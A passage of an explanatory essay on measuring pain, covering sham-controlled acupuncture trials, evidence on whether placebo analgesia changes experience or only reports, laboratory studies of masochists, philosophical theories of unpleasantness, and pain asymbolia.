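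The comparison with sham may also understate what needles do. If shallow needling in the wrong place has a physical effect, then subtracting the sham group's improvement removes part of the real effect. Vickers and colleagues found some support for this. Acupuncture beat sham by 0.17 standard deviations when the sham treatment pierced the skin, and by 0.48 when it didn't. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the gap between the two figures mostly disappears when one research group's trials, which had unusually large effects, are excluded.

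In the same data, it also made no clear difference whether practitioners followed traditional Chinese or Western methods, chose points for each patient or used a fixed set, or had many years of experience. These results fit poorly with acupuncture theory, and if needles work, their effect probably doesn't depend on exact placement.

The main reason to doubt the 0.2 is that the trials are not fully blind. *Acupuncture as treatment of cancer-therapy induced fatigue* points out that acupuncturists have to know which treatment they are giving and may be more encouraging when it is the real one. Patients can also pick up cues from the needle. According to The Hospitalist, patients in the neck-pain trial's real acupuncture groups felt a specific sensation after needling. The physician Ganatra says that some of the patients' benefit in the sciatica trial may have come from knowing which treatment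 they had.

A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. The researchers in the migraine trial asked patients to guess their treatment and calculated an index that runs from 1, if everyone in a group guesses correctly, to −1, if everyone guesses wrongly. It was 0.60 for real acupuncture and −0.40 for sham. If every patient made a guess, 80% of the real group and 70% of the sham group thought they'd had real acupuncture. For this gap of 10 percentage points to produce a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, believing they'd had real acupuncture would have to produce an implausible benefit of 2 standard deviations, four times the whole benefit of acupuncture.

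But sham needles don't always fool people this well. In one of the validation studies, with 40 healthy volunteers, 80% of those who had a real needle thought it was real, compared with 40% of those who had a sham. With a gap of 40 percentage points, belief would only need an effect of half a standard deviation. This is still twice the effect that confident acupuncturists had in Suarez-Almazor and colleagues' study, but it's no longer absurd. The calculation also treats belief as all or nothing, although a patient who feels a strong ache may be much more certain than one who is guessing.

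A small specific effect is therefore more likely than not, and it may be considerably larger for some conditions, such as sciatica. A better test would also blind the acupuncturist. *Effect of Acupuncture for Chronic Nonspecific Low Back Pain* (Yajima, Takayama and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial using needles designed so that neither the patient nor the practitioner can tell which kind is in use. The researchers will record the electrical activity of muscles as well as patients' own ratings. A patient's wish to be helpful is less likely to affect the muscle recordings, although a relaxed muscle doesn't necessarily mean that the pain has gone.

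### Does the pain change, or only the report?

Placebo analgesia is a fall in reported pain caused by a patient's belief in a treatment or by its setting, rather than by its active ingredient. After ten sessions with a kind and attentive acupuncturist, a patient may feel ungrateful giving the same number as before, and so report less pain without feeling less. Politeness could therefore explain the 8 points that sham needling adds in Vickers and colleagues' example.

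DeBar and colleagues' results give some reason to worry that patients rated acupuncture generously. After three months, acupuncture beat usual care by 0.32 standard deviations on the disability questionnaire, by 0.52 on pain intensity, and by 0.86 on patients' ratings of how much their pain had changed. Half of the acupuncture patients called their pain much or moderately better, compared with 18.5% of usual-care patients. The gap was largest on the measure closest to a direct question about whether the treatment had worked. Generous ratings could explain this pattern, but so could acupuncture changing how patients' backs felt more than what they could do.

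In *Is the Placebo Powerless?*, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2001) raised the same worry about placebos in general. They compared placebo treatment with no treatment and found that placebos lowered pain by only about 6.5 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. They could not rule out that patients' reports were biased.

Patients can report an improvement that an instrument doesn't detect, as happened in an asthma trial. Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues (2011), in *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma*, measured how much air patients could force out in one second. It rose by 20% after a real inhaler, and by about 7% after a fake inhaler, sham acupuncture or no treatment. But patients reported about as much improvement after the fake inhaler (45%) and sham acupuncture (46%) as after the real inhaler (50%), and much less after no treatment (21%).

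The patients may actually have felt less breathless, rather than saying so out of politeness, even though their lungs worked as badly as before. Doctors can check airflow separately in asthma, but with pain the experience itself is what they want to measure, so researchers have had to look for indirect evidence.

#### Blocking the body's opioids

One way to test whether a placebo relieves pain, or only leads people to report less of it out of politeness, is to give them naloxone. This drug blocks the receptors on which morphine and the body's own opioids act. If the placebo relieves pain by releasing those opioids, naloxone should bring the pain back. There is no obvious reason it would change what people report out of politeness.

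Levine, Gordon and Fields (1978) tried this in *The Mechanism of Placebo Analgesia* with patients who had just had wisdom teeth removed. Naloxone increased pain in the patients whom a placebo had helped, but not in the others. This was the first good evidence that placebo analgesia has a chemical basis. However, naloxone may make pain worse by blocking opioids that the body releases after surgery even without a placebo. Gracely, Dubner and colleagues (1983) confirmed this in *Placebo and naloxone can alter post-surgical pain by separate mechanisms*, where naloxone also increased pain in patients who had not had a placebo.

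In *Neuropharmacological Dissection of Placebo Analgesia*, Amanzio and Benedetti (1999) put a tourniquet on volunteers' arms and measured how long they could bear the pain. On earlier days, some volunteers had received morphine, and others had received ketorolac, a painkiller that doesn't act on opioid receptors. When the researchers secretly substituted an inactive injection, both groups could still bear the pain for longer than before. Naloxone abolished this improvement in people who had received morphine, but not in people who had received ketorolac and had not been led to expect relief. If naloxone just made pain worse, or made people less willing to please the experimenter, it should have shortened both groups' times.

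This result is hard to explain if placebos change only what people say. Naloxone might affect mood or motivation, and these might matter more after morphine than after ketorolac, but this explanation seems rather contrived. The experiment also shows that there is more than one kind of placebo analgesia, so evidence about one kind may not apply to another.

#### The spinal cord and the brain

Researchers can also look for changes in the nervous system before the signal reaches the parts of the brain that produce a report. Eippert, Finsterbusch and colleagues (2009), in *Direct Evidence for Spinal Cord Involvement in Placebo Analgesia*, scanned volunteers' spinal cords with fMRI, which tracks nerve activity through changes in blood oxygen. They rubbed a cream into the arm and then applied painful heat. When volunteers believed that the cream was a painkiller, they reported less pain, and the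 heat produced less activity in the part of the cord that receives signals from the arm. A wish to please the experimenter would not obviously reduce that activity. But the study was small, and the spinal cord is difficult to scan because it is thin and moves with every breath.

Much larger brain studies have had different results. *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature* (Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager, 2018) combined data on 603 healthy people from 20 experiments. It compared how much placebos changed people's pain ratings with how much they changed the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS), a weighted pattern of brain activity that researchers trained to predict those ratings. Placebos lowered the ratings by 0.66 standard deviations and the NPS by only 0.08.

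Noise may explain part of the difference, since random error in a brain measure makes any effect on it look smaller in standard deviations. But noise can't easily explain the results of *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, a preregistered study of 392 people. The placebo clearly lowered ratings of painful heat, and also of painful pressure, which the researchers had not used when training people to expect relief. It did not lower the NPS, and the statistical analysis strongly supported the absence of an effect. It also did not reduce activity in the brain regions that receive pain signals from the spinal cord, and in some of them activity during painful pressure increased.

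This result is hard to reconcile with the spinal cord study. If the placebo had weakened the signal in the cord, those regions should have responded less. Some placebo procedures may act on the cord while others don't, but the small study is also more likely to be wrong.

The placebo changed brain activity as well as what people reported. The same 392 people showed lower activity in another pattern, the Stimulus Intensity Independent Pain Signature (SIIPS), which captures influences on pain other than the strength of the stimulus. Activity also changed in regions involved in motivation and value, and people whose ratings fell more showed larger changes in the brain. Zunhammer, Spisák and colleagues (2021) again combined 603 people from 20 studies in a follow-up analysis of the whole brain, *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data*.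 *Pandora's Box*, a short commentary on it, lists reduced activity in the insula and parts of the thalamus, both of which respond to painful stimuli, and increased activity in frontal and parietal regions.

Researchers trained the SIIPS on people's ratings too. It may reflect how people feel, but it may also reflect how they settle on a number, so a fall in the SIIPS is compatible with either view. The NPS result is also ambiguous, because if the NPS mostly follows the incoming signal, it could stay the same while the person feels less pain.

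Overall, the evidence favours a real change in experience. The best evidence is that naloxone undoes placebo effects selectively, which politeness can't easily explain. The brain scans suggest that the change usually comes late, in how the brain evaluates the signal, so it may affect how bad the pain feels more than how strong it is. But nearly all of this evidence comes from healthy volunteers who felt brief pain in a laboratory. If a patient who has had back pain for eight years rates it 8 points lower after sham needling, nobody yet knows how much of that drop is relief.

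## Masochism and other pain that is wanted

Acupuncture patients put up with the needle for the sake of the treatment, but masochists seem to want the pain itself. They seek out whipping and other painful acts, usually as part of sex. This makes it difficult to measure how bad their pain feels. If a man asks his partner to hit him harder, the blows may not feel bad to him, or they may feel very bad and he may like that.

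### Laser pulses and masochistic pictures

*Contextual modulation of pain in masochists* (Kamping, Andoh and colleagues, 2016) compared 16 masochists with 16 controls. Volunteers qualified as masochists if they preferred the submissive role and more than half of their sex life involved painful activities such as flogging. The researchers used laser pulses, which feel like pinpricks, on the back of each person's left hand. They adjusted the laser until each person rated the pulses at about 3 or 4 out of 10 before starting the experiment.

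The volunteers then lay in a brain scanner and felt the pulses in sets of ten, either with no picture or while looking at a neutral, positive, negative or masochistic one. After each set they rated the pain's intensity and unpleasantness. The two groups gave similar ratings except with the masochistic pictures:

| Average rating, 0 to 10 | Masochists, no picture | Masochists, masochistic picture | Controls, no picture | Controls, masochistic picture |
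|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 2.42 | 2.18 | 2.95 | 3.52 |
| Unpleasantness | 2.23 | 1.59 | 2.69 | 3.24 |

Kamping and colleagues describe this as a reduction in the masochists' pain and liken its size to the effect of opioids. That seems generous. With the masochistic pictures, the masochists' intensity ratings fell by only 0.24 points, while the controls' rose by 0.57. The controls, who disliked the pictures, therefore accounted for about 70% of the extra gap between the groups in intensity, and a little under half of it in unpleasantness. The masochists' unpleasantness ratings fell by 0.64 points, but the main test compared the two groups with each other, so it doesn't show that this fall was more than chance.

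General excitement probably doesn't explain the gap, because both groups found the masochistic pictures equally arousing. The masochists found them more pleasant, with an average rating of 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 3.4 for the controls.

The brain scans only partly matched the researchers' predictions. They expected the masochistic pictures to reduce masochists' activity in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, two regions they associate with the unpleasantness of pain, and to increase activity in reward regions. Neither difference appeared when they compared the groups directly. Instead, the masochists had more activity in the parietal operculum, a region that processes touch and pain and combines them with what a person sees. When activity there rose, activity in the insula tended to fall, which did not happen in the controls. Kamping and colleagues suggest that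 the operculum reduces the unpleasantness of the pain. This is possible, but a correlation in 16 people cannot show that one region is suppressing another.

### Pain outside the chosen setting

Masochism would be easier to explain if masochists were simply less sensitive to pain, but the evidence on this is mixed. Wuyts, De Neef and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond pain*, measured pain thresholds, the point at which a stimulus starts to hurt, in 67 people who practise sadomasochism and 24 who don't. The practitioners had higher thresholds overall, and the thresholds of those in the submissive role rose further for a while after a session. But Kamping and colleagues found no difference in thresholds. Vetterlein, Kirrinnis and colleagues (2026), in *Gaining the Upper Hand?*, also found no difference in how painful people expected everyday mishaps to be. In their matched sample of 428 people, those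 with a sadomasochistic preference gave an average rating of 3.84 out of 10, and the others gave 3.96.

A person's pain threshold is also a poor guide to how bad a pain well above it feels. According to the review *An Evolutionary Psychological Approach Toward BDSM Interest and Behavior*, BDSM practitioners find a bad back or a broken limb just as intense and uncomfortable as other people do. However, in an earlier study that Vetterlein and colleagues cite, people who practised masochism rated everyday pain about as unpleasant as controls did, but also said they got more pleasure from it.

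In *Differential Effects of Painful and Non-Painful Stimulation on Tactile Processing*, Pollok, Krause and colleagues (2010) gave masochists and controls laser pulses without showing them masochistic pictures, and asked them to rate how pleasant the pulses were from −10 to 10. The controls gave an average rating of −1.5 and the masochists +4.5, although the two groups did not differ significantly in how intense they found the pain.

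This seems to conflict with Kamping and colleagues' trials without pictures, in which masochists found the pulses about as unpleasant as controls did. Part of the reason may be that Kamping and colleagues' scale started at zero, so nobody could rate a pulse as pleasant. Pollok and colleagues also analysed only nine masochists and had recruited most of them through internet forums. Someone who volunteers as a masochist and is then hit on the hand with a laser may treat the laboratory as a masochistic setting.

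All of these results depend on what people say. Baudic, Poindessous-Jazat and Bouhassira (2022), in *Pain and masochistic behaviour*, measured a reflex instead. They gave electric shocks to a nerve in the leg and recorded how strongly a muscle at the back of the thigh contracted. Masochistic images weakened this reflex in 15 men who practised masochism, but tended to strengthen it in 15 controls. Other images affected both groups similarly, and the groups had similar thresholds for painful heat and cold.

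The reflex runs entirely through the spinal cord, so it is hard to see how a wish to give the right answer would weaken it. Baudic and colleagues conclude that the masochistic setting leads the brain to send pain-inhibiting signals down the spinal cord. *Assessing signs of central sensitization*, a review of physiological measures, notes that some researchers call the reflex an "objective" measure of pain because it tends to appear at about the stimulus strength at which people start to feel pain. But the reflex measures nociception. A weaker reflex suggests that less of the signal is getting through, but doesn't show whether the man enjoys what he still feels.

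### Relief and chilli

People with no interest in masochism can also rate a painful stimulus as pleasant. In *The importance of context* (2013), Leknes, Berna and colleagues applied heat to the arms of 16 healthy volunteers in two sessions. In one session, each trial brought either harmless warmth or moderately painful heat (about 49 °C on average). In the other, each trial brought either the same moderate heat or intensely painful heat (about 53 °C). An arrow always signalled when the moderate heat was coming, so the volunteers weren't mistaking it for something else.

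Volunteers rated the sensation from −5 (very painful) to +5 (very pleasant). The moderate heat averaged −1.2 when the alternative was warmth and +1.1 when the alternative was intense pain. With intense pain as the alternative, volunteers also sweated less in response to the moderate heat and showed less activity in the insula and anterior cingulate, but more in frontal regions that respond to rewards.

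The obvious explanation is that the volunteers enjoyed the relief and not the heat. Leknes and colleagues tried to separate the two by also asking volunteers how they felt about getting the outcome they got rather than the alternative. But the more a volunteer's feelings about the outcome improved, the more their rating of the sensation tended to improve, so volunteers may not have answered the two questions separately.

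The scale is a bigger problem. It runs from "painful" to "pleasant", so nobody could choose both, and Leknes and colleagues accept that their volunteers may have had mixed feelings. A second set of ratings offers some evidence that they did. After each session, the volunteers rated how painful the moderate heat had been on a separate scale from 0 to 10. The average was 5.3 when the alternative was warmth and 3.4 when the alternative was worse. The second figure is much lower, but still well above the 1.0 they gave to harmless warmth. On average, then, they rated the same heat as pleasant on one scale and painful on the other.

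Chilli is a more everyday example, and its appeal can't be relief at avoiding something worse. The psychologist Paul Rozin uses "benign masochism" to mean the enjoyment of experiences that the body reacts to as dangerous but the person knows are safe. Chilli burns the mouth without injuring it, and people who love it will choose a hotter dish over a milder one. Rozin suggests that they enjoy the mismatch between their body's reaction and the lack of danger. This could also apply to roller coasters and sad films, but it fits whipping less well because whipping can cause injury.

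### What does the masochist enjoy?

There are at least three ways to understand someone who wants pain. The pain may not be unpleasant to them. It may be unpleasant, but come with something they enjoy. Or its unpleasantness may be part of what they want.

In *The Penumbral Theory of Masochistic Pleasure* (2014), the philosopher Colin Klein accepts that some people only put up with pain for the sake of something else, such as a tattoo or the mild euphoria from the body's own opioids. But he argues that this can't explain every case. People who merely put up with pain are usually happy to get the same result without it, while some masochists pay extra for a sex worker to whip them. Children wiggle loose teeth, and adults press on bruises, with no further goal in mind. Klein himself often eats hot chillies alone because he likes the burn.

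A more subtle version of the same idea is that the masochist enjoys a larger whole that has pain as a necessary part. A marathon runner can't avoid the pain by taking a taxi, because getting through it is part of what makes finishing worthwhile. Klein replies that this account is too broad. He might like a scruffy cinema, uncomfortable seats included, without enjoying the discomfort. He makes a similar objection to the philosopher Fred Feldman, who suggests that the masochist is pleased that he is feeling a painful sensation. A patient who wakes from an operation might be pleased that her leg hurts, because it means the surgeon didn't amputate it. She isn't a masochist, and for the same reason Leknes and colleagues' volunteers weren't either.

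Klein himself thinks masochists enjoy pain that is almost too much to bear. He calls this the penumbral theory, after the half-shadow at the edge of a full one. People push a loose tooth until it is nearly too painful, back off, and repeat. Chilli lovers want a burn that is intense but not quite too intense, and a manual for sadomasochists that Klein quotes advises making each stroke hard enough that the recipient gasps but not so hard that they pull away. People may enjoy this edge because it is new to them, because staying there takes self-control, or because they trust the person keeping them there.

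In Klein's account, the person feels a bodily pain as painful and feels that painfulness as pleasant. The pain repels and attracts them at the same time, for different reasons. Klein thinks this is no more contradictory than one object both pushing and pulling you. His account also explains why pleasant pain is rare, since most pains are either well short of the limit of what the person can bear or past it.

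Vetterlein and colleagues' survey gives the theory some support. People with a sadomasochistic preference agreed much more strongly than others that pain is a challenge (3.57 against 2.63 on a five-point scale), and this view predicted the preference better than sensitivity to pain did. But the survey can't show that they enjoy the pain because of the challenge.

The laboratory results fit Klein's theory less well. The masochists in Pollok and colleagues' study rated the pulses as clearly pleasant but only 3.1 out of 10 in intensity, which is presumably well below the edge of what they could bear. Klein might say that this was a different kind of pleasure, or that wiggling a loose tooth isn't very painful either. But then it is unclear what "the edge" means. If it is the most pain someone can bear, few people reach it with a loose tooth. If it is the point at which they choose to stop, anyone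 who continues until then reaches it, and the theory has little content.

### How to find out

A good way to distinguish these explanations would be to change one part of the experience at a time and ask whether the masochist still likes it as much. Nobody can do this cleanly yet, but the predictions are clear enough:

| What the person enjoys | If everything stayed except the pain | If the sensation stayed but stopped being unpleasant |
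|---|---|---|
| The sensation, which isn't unpleasant to them | Less enjoyable | No change |
| Something else that comes with the pain | As enjoyable or more | More enjoyable |
| The unpleasantness of the pain | Less enjoyable | Less enjoyable |

Some of this can be tested now. If the pleasure comes from the body's own opioids, naloxone, which blocks them, should spoil the pleasure without removing the pain. Researchers could also strengthen a stimulus in small steps up to a person's limit and have the person rate pleasure and unpleasantness on separate scales. On Klein's theory, pleasure should be highest just below the limit, when unpleasantness is also high. If the pain isn't unpleasant to masochists, their unpleasantness ratings should stay low as the pleasure increases.

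None of the laboratory experiments with masochists described above used separate scales for pleasure and unpleasantness. Kamping and colleagues' scale couldn't record pleasure, and Pollok and colleagues' single scale couldn't record pleasure and unpleasantness together. The best evidence that the two can coexist is the earlier study of everyday pain, in which people reported both. The masochists in Kamping and colleagues' experiment also rated the pain's unpleasantness at 1.59 even while looking at pictures they liked. So the masochistic setting probably makes pain somewhat weaker and less unpleasant, without making it entirely pleasant. We don't yet know whether the remaining unpleasantness is part of the attraction, and the answer may well differ between masochists.

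### Is unpleasantness a feeling or a desire?

The question is also philosophically hard because it is not obvious what it would mean for a sensation to be unpleasant to someone who wants it.

According to the felt-quality theory, unpleasantness is part of how an experience feels, just as a sound's loudness is part of how it sounds. The theory can easily describe someone who wants an unpleasant pain, because a person can want an experience that has this quality. Klein's theory is of this type, since he thinks painfulness is a feeling that a burn, a very bright light and grief share.

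Heathwood (2006) defends the opposite view in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*. On this view, a sensation is unpleasant if and only if the person feeling it wants, at the time, not to be feeling it, and wants this for its own sake. The last condition is needed because people can want a sensation for some further reason. Someone who cleans a cut with alcohol may want to feel the sting because it shows that the alcohol is working. The sting is still unpleasant, because apart from that reason they would want it gone.

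Heathwood quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 1984 that a pain is worse "the more it is unwanted". Parfit later moved to a related view, that a sensation is unpleasant because the person dislikes it while feeling it. Disliking a sensation is different from wanting it to stop, so on this view a masochist could dislike the sting of the whip but want it to continue.

The main argument for the desire theory is that unpleasant sensations seem to have no feeling in common. Nausea, an itch and a burnt finger feel different, and Heathwood thinks all they share is that we want to be rid of them. Klein thinks he can detect a shared feeling, and it is hard to see how introspection could settle this. A supporter of felt qualities could reply that unpleasantness is like loudness, since a drum and a flute can be equally loud even though they sound very different. The desire theory better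 explains why pleasant and unpleasant are opposites, because wanting something to happen is the opposite of wanting it not to. It is much less clear why two feelings would be opposites.

Masochism looks like a counterexample to the desire theory. Feldman describes a similar case, in which a scientist makes himself dizzy for research and eventually comes to want the dizziness for its own sake, though it still feels unpleasant. Heathwood replies that if the scientist wants the feeling for its own sake, he is attracted to it, so he likes it, and so it is pleasant to him. Heathwood thinks we find this odd only because we wouldn't like the feeling ourselves. His mother finds spicy food painful, but it would be silly for her to conclude that his vindaloo is unpleasant to him.

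This is convincing about vindaloo, but less so about someone who says that the pain feels awful and that he wants it for that reason. Heathwood can answer this as he answers a case about pins and needles. Someone who wants to feel pins and needles because the feeling is interesting doesn't want it purely for its own sake, so the desire theory doesn't imply that it is pleasant. Similarly, a masochist who wants pain because it tests his self-control could still want relief from it for its own sake. The theory would then count his pain as unpleasant.

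So the desire theory can describe each kind of masochist, but only by relying on a fine distinction between wanting a sensation for itself and wanting it for a reason. Most people probably couldn't say which they are doing.

A more general objection is that the desire theory reverses the order of explanation. We want a toothache to stop because it is unpleasant, but the theory seems to imply that we want it to stop because we want it to stop. Heathwood answers that we can want to avoid a future toothache because we know we will want it to stop when it comes. For a present toothache, he accepts that the theory is counterintuitive but argues that its advantages outweigh this. He could add that we want the toothache to stop because it throbs. A throb is a feeling, but it doesn't have to come with an extra feeling of unpleasantness.

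### What each theory means for measurement

Suppose Dora, a masochist, and Ed, who isn't one, both rate the intensity of a laser pulse at 6. An experimenter offers to switch the laser off. Ed accepts at once and Dora refuses. If unpleasantness is a felt quality, Dora's refusal is weak evidence of how unpleasant the pulse is for her, since she may feel just what Ed feels and want it anyway. Researchers would have to rely on her description of the feeling, or on a brain measure they had already checked against what people say.

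If unpleasantness depends on desire, her refusal is much better evidence. Researchers could measure how bad a pain is by how much someone would give up to end it, provided they could exclude other motives, such as wanting to please a partner or look brave. They would also have to ask during the pain, because Heathwood defines unpleasantness by what the person wants while feeling the sensation. A patient who says a week later that she would go through it again isn't reporting how unpleasant it was.

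The desire theory also provides a natural zero, at which the person neither wants the sensation nor wants it gone. Pain intensity has a different zero, so someone might rate a pain's intensity at 3 while being indifferent to it. Heathwood argues that pleasures and pains are comparable on this theory, because wanting a sensation and wanting it gone are opposite directions of the same attitude. But to build a ratio scale, researchers would still have to explain what makes one desire twice as strong as another.

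Heathwood's theory also suggests that pain scores leave out part of what matters morally. He imagines a torturer called Tina who avoids causing pain. She makes her victims wear itchy jumpers and won't let them scratch, feeds them rotten food until they feel sick, and holds their heads under water. Her victims could truthfully report little or no pain. A rule against hurting people is obviously meant to forbid this, so Heathwood concludes that what matters is unpleasantness, whether or not it comes from pain. Someone who thinks unpleasantness is a felt quality could accept that conclusion too.

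Neither theory makes it easy to compare the unpleasantness of pain between people. If unpleasantness is a feeling, we can't compare Dora's directly with Ed's. If it is a desire, we need to know whether Ed wants the laser off more than another volunteer does, but each person's choices show only how strongly they want it off compared with other things they want.

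## Patients who feel pain and do not mind it

A few patients with brain damage seem neither to want pain nor to avoid it. They say that a pinprick hurts, but they smile and leave their hand where it is. Neurologists call this condition pain asymbolia. If these patients describe their experience correctly, a pain can be strong without being at all unpleasant, so knowing how strong a pain is may not tell us how bad it is.

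### What the patients did and said

The psychiatrists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel published the first case in 1928. Their patient was an elderly woman with receptive aphasia, or difficulty understanding language. Stengel, Oldham and Ehrenberg later wrote that she barely drew back from painful stimuli and sometimes followed them with her hand "as if to invite more pain". When the doctors pricked her left hand and asked whether it hurt, she said that it did, but that she didn't know what it really was, and that perhaps her heart hurt. An autopsy found damage centred on the supramarginal gyrus. Klein and Duval point out that this area lies over the insula, so the damage may well have reached the insula or its connections (*Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*, 2023).

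The best-known later cases are six patients described in *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988). Each had damage to one side of the brain, four on the left and two on the right, and in all six the damage also included the insula. The researchers pricked and pinched them, squeezed their calves and Achilles tendons, and applied painful heat. None pulled away or winced, and some laughed. Their hearts still beat faster and they still sweated, as happens in other people.

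Asymbolics also ignore dangers that haven't hurt them yet. *Pains that Don't Hurt* (Bain, 2014) lists examples from the old case reports. Patients did nothing when doctors came at them with hammers and knives, and some put their fingers in flames. One man recognised the horn of a lorry coming towards him, but didn't react and was nearly run over. All but one of Berthier and colleagues' patients also ignored spoken warnings.

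It is less certain that these patients felt pain. The best evidence that they did is a test in which Berthier and colleagues gave three of them increasingly strong electric shocks. The patients first called the shock painful at an average of 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. This difference of about 30% was not statistically significant, but a comparison of three people with five could easily miss a real difference. The researchers had also required normal pain perception for the diagnosis, so their results can't show that people with asymbolia generally have it.

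*Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) argues that the patients' reports are even weaker evidence. Many patients had aphasia and may not have understood the questions, and "Did that hurt?" is a leading question. Their answers also conflict. One patient said of a stimulus that "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me", while two patients in a 1948 study repeatedly said that a pin did not hurt, even when it drew blood. Two of the ten patients Schilder and Stengel reported on in 1931 remembered the doctors hurting them but said they had not felt it.

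These are good reasons not to treat asymbolia as a proven case of pain without unpleasantness, but they don't show that no patient felt pain. A few asymbolics had little or no aphasia, and they had all felt ordinary pain for decades before their illness, so they could compare the new experience with it. Some of the patients who denied feeling pain may have had a different condition.

### Surgery and morphine

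Patients without asymbolia have described something similar after treatment for severe pain. Some had a lobotomy, in which a surgeon cuts connections to the front of the brain, and others had a cingulotomy, which destroys part of the anterior cingulate cortex. According to the philosopher Shriver, surgeons have used cingulotomy for the pain of terminal cancer. Afterwards, patients say the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Some patients say the same after a large dose of morphine.

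Unlike asymbolics, lobotomy patients still wince and pull away when something new hurts them, as Bain notes. This suggests that the operation mainly reduces their anxiety about a long-lasting pain, and that pain itself can still be unpleasant to them. Morphine can weaken the pain, and Klein and Duval point out that powerful opiates make people poor judges of their own experience. The philosopher Nikola Grahek weighed all of these cases in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* and, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, concluded that only asymbolia was a clear-cut case of pain without any unpleasantness.

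Still, the treated patients may be better evidence for the weaker claim that unpleasantness can fall much further than intensity, because there are many more of them and most could presumably understand the question.

### Hypnosis and the two pathways

Healthy people can also find the same pain more or less unpleasant. In *Pain Affect Encoded in Human Anterior Cingulate But Not Somatosensory Cortex* (1997), Rainville, Duncan and colleagues had hypnotised volunteers put a hand in painfully hot water, always at 47 °C, and suggested that it would feel more or less unpleasant. The volunteers' unpleasantness ratings changed accordingly, but their intensity ratings stayed about the same. Brain scans showed that activity in the anterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with unpleasantness. Activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which helps people tell where and how strongly something touches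 them, did not change significantly.

Hypnotised volunteers may be especially willing to give the answer they think the researcher wants. The change in the anterior cingulate makes this less likely to be the full explanation, but doesn't rule it out, because that region is also active when people concentrate or choose between answers. In a second study, from 1999, the same group gave suggestions about intensity instead, and these changed the ratings of both intensity and unpleasantness. So unpleasantness normally changes with intensity, but it can also change when intensity doesn't.

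Findings like these led to a simple account, which Shriver summarises. Pain signals from the spinal cord split into at least two pathways in the brain. A sensory pathway registers where the pain is, how strong it is and whether it burns or cuts, and an affective pathway makes it unpleasant and motivates the person to avoid it. On this account, asymbolics have lost the affective pathway but kept the sensory one.

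If so, damage to the sensory pathway should have the opposite effect, and one patient seems to show this. *Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion* (1999) describes a 57-year-old man whose stroke had affected his somatosensory cortex. When a laser struck the affected hand, he felt something clearly unpleasant that he wanted to avoid, but he could not say what it was or exactly where it was. He may have felt unpleasantness without pain, or an ordinary pain that he could not locate or describe.

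Roger, the brain-damaged man whose doctors compared pain to a radio, is a much bigger problem for the simple account. He had extensive damage on both sides of the brain to the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala, the regions that were supposed to make pain unpleasant. On that account, he should have been indifferent to pain, but he grimaced, cried out and pulled away, and his reactions were sometimes stronger than normal. Other regions may have taken over during the many years since his illness. Even so, we can't infer from damage to these regions that a patient doesn't mind pain, and it is hard to see how activity in them could be a simple measure of unpleasantness.

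Intensity and unpleasantness can still be distinct, just as a car's speed and fuel consumption are different quantities even though no part of the engine produces only one of them.

### What is missing in asymbolia?

Grahek argues that the patients' pain lacks unpleasantness. This explains why they don't wince, but not why the man ignored the lorry. Bain points out that people who cannot feel pain at all still try to avoid injury, because they know that injury is bad for them. Patients with asymbolia seem worse at this than they are.

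Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues instead that asymbolics feel ordinary pain but have lost the capacity to care about their bodies, so a threat to their body no longer matters to them, whether it comes from a needle or a lorry. Bain compares the two accounts to faults in a burglar alarm system. In Grahek's account, the system detects the burglar but the alarm doesn't sound, whereas in Klein's the alarm sounds but nobody responds.

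Klein's view also connects asymbolia with depersonalisation, a more common condition in which people feel detached from themselves. Klein and Duval quote a patient of the French psychologist Pierre Janet who said of an injury that "it was a pain that did not reach the soul". This closely resembles asymbolia, although the patient also said that the arm felt like withdrawing, which suggests that the pain still produced some urge to act.

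Bain agrees that asymbolics have stopped caring about their bodies, but objects that Klein can't explain why they don't even wince. If their pain were as unpleasant as ever, we would expect them to at least grimace, and it would be strange for them to say that it didn't bother them. He therefore combines the two views, arguing that the patients no longer care about their bodies and that this is why their pain isn't unpleasant.

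This is the neatest explanation of the whole pattern, but the pattern may not have a single explanation. A stroke damages whatever tissue the blocked artery supplied, so a patient may stop finding pain unpleasant and stop fearing lorries for separate reasons. Griffith and Kind even doubt that asymbolia is one condition. They compare it to being mute, which can result from losing either language or the vocal cords.

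They also argue that if pain by its nature has several parts, one part on its own can't be pain. This only follows if pain needs all of its parts. A dog normally has four legs, but a dog that has lost one is still a dog. Bain and Brady (2014), in *Pain, Pleasure, and Unpleasure*, suggest that whether to call such experiences "pain" is something we decide rather than discover. That seems right, but the choice of word matters little for measurement. It matters more whether the strength of a sensation and its unpleasantness can vary independently.

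According to Griffith and Kind, the philosopher Thomas Park holds a more modest view, that asymbolics' pain is unpleasant but much less so than normal. The shock test gives this some support. The gap between a painful shock and an intolerable one was over 600% wider for the three patients than for the healthy people, but the patients apparently did have a limit. They would have had little reason to call a shock intolerable if it didn't bother them at all. For these three, at least, a large fall in unpleasantness is more plausible than its complete disappearance.

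### Pain as a verdict or a command

Asymbolia matters to philosophers partly because they can use it to test theories of what makes pain unpleasant. One view is that the unpleasantness consists in not wanting the sensation. Two other theories explain it by the message a pain conveys.

The first is evaluativism, which Bain defends. It says that being in pain is having an experience that represents part of one's body as damaged, much as vision can represent a cube as red. The pain is unpleasant if it also represents that damage as bad for the person. This fits his account of asymbolia well. A woman who no longer cares about her body might still feel that something is damaging her hand, but the damage would not strike her as bad, so the pain would not be unpleasant.

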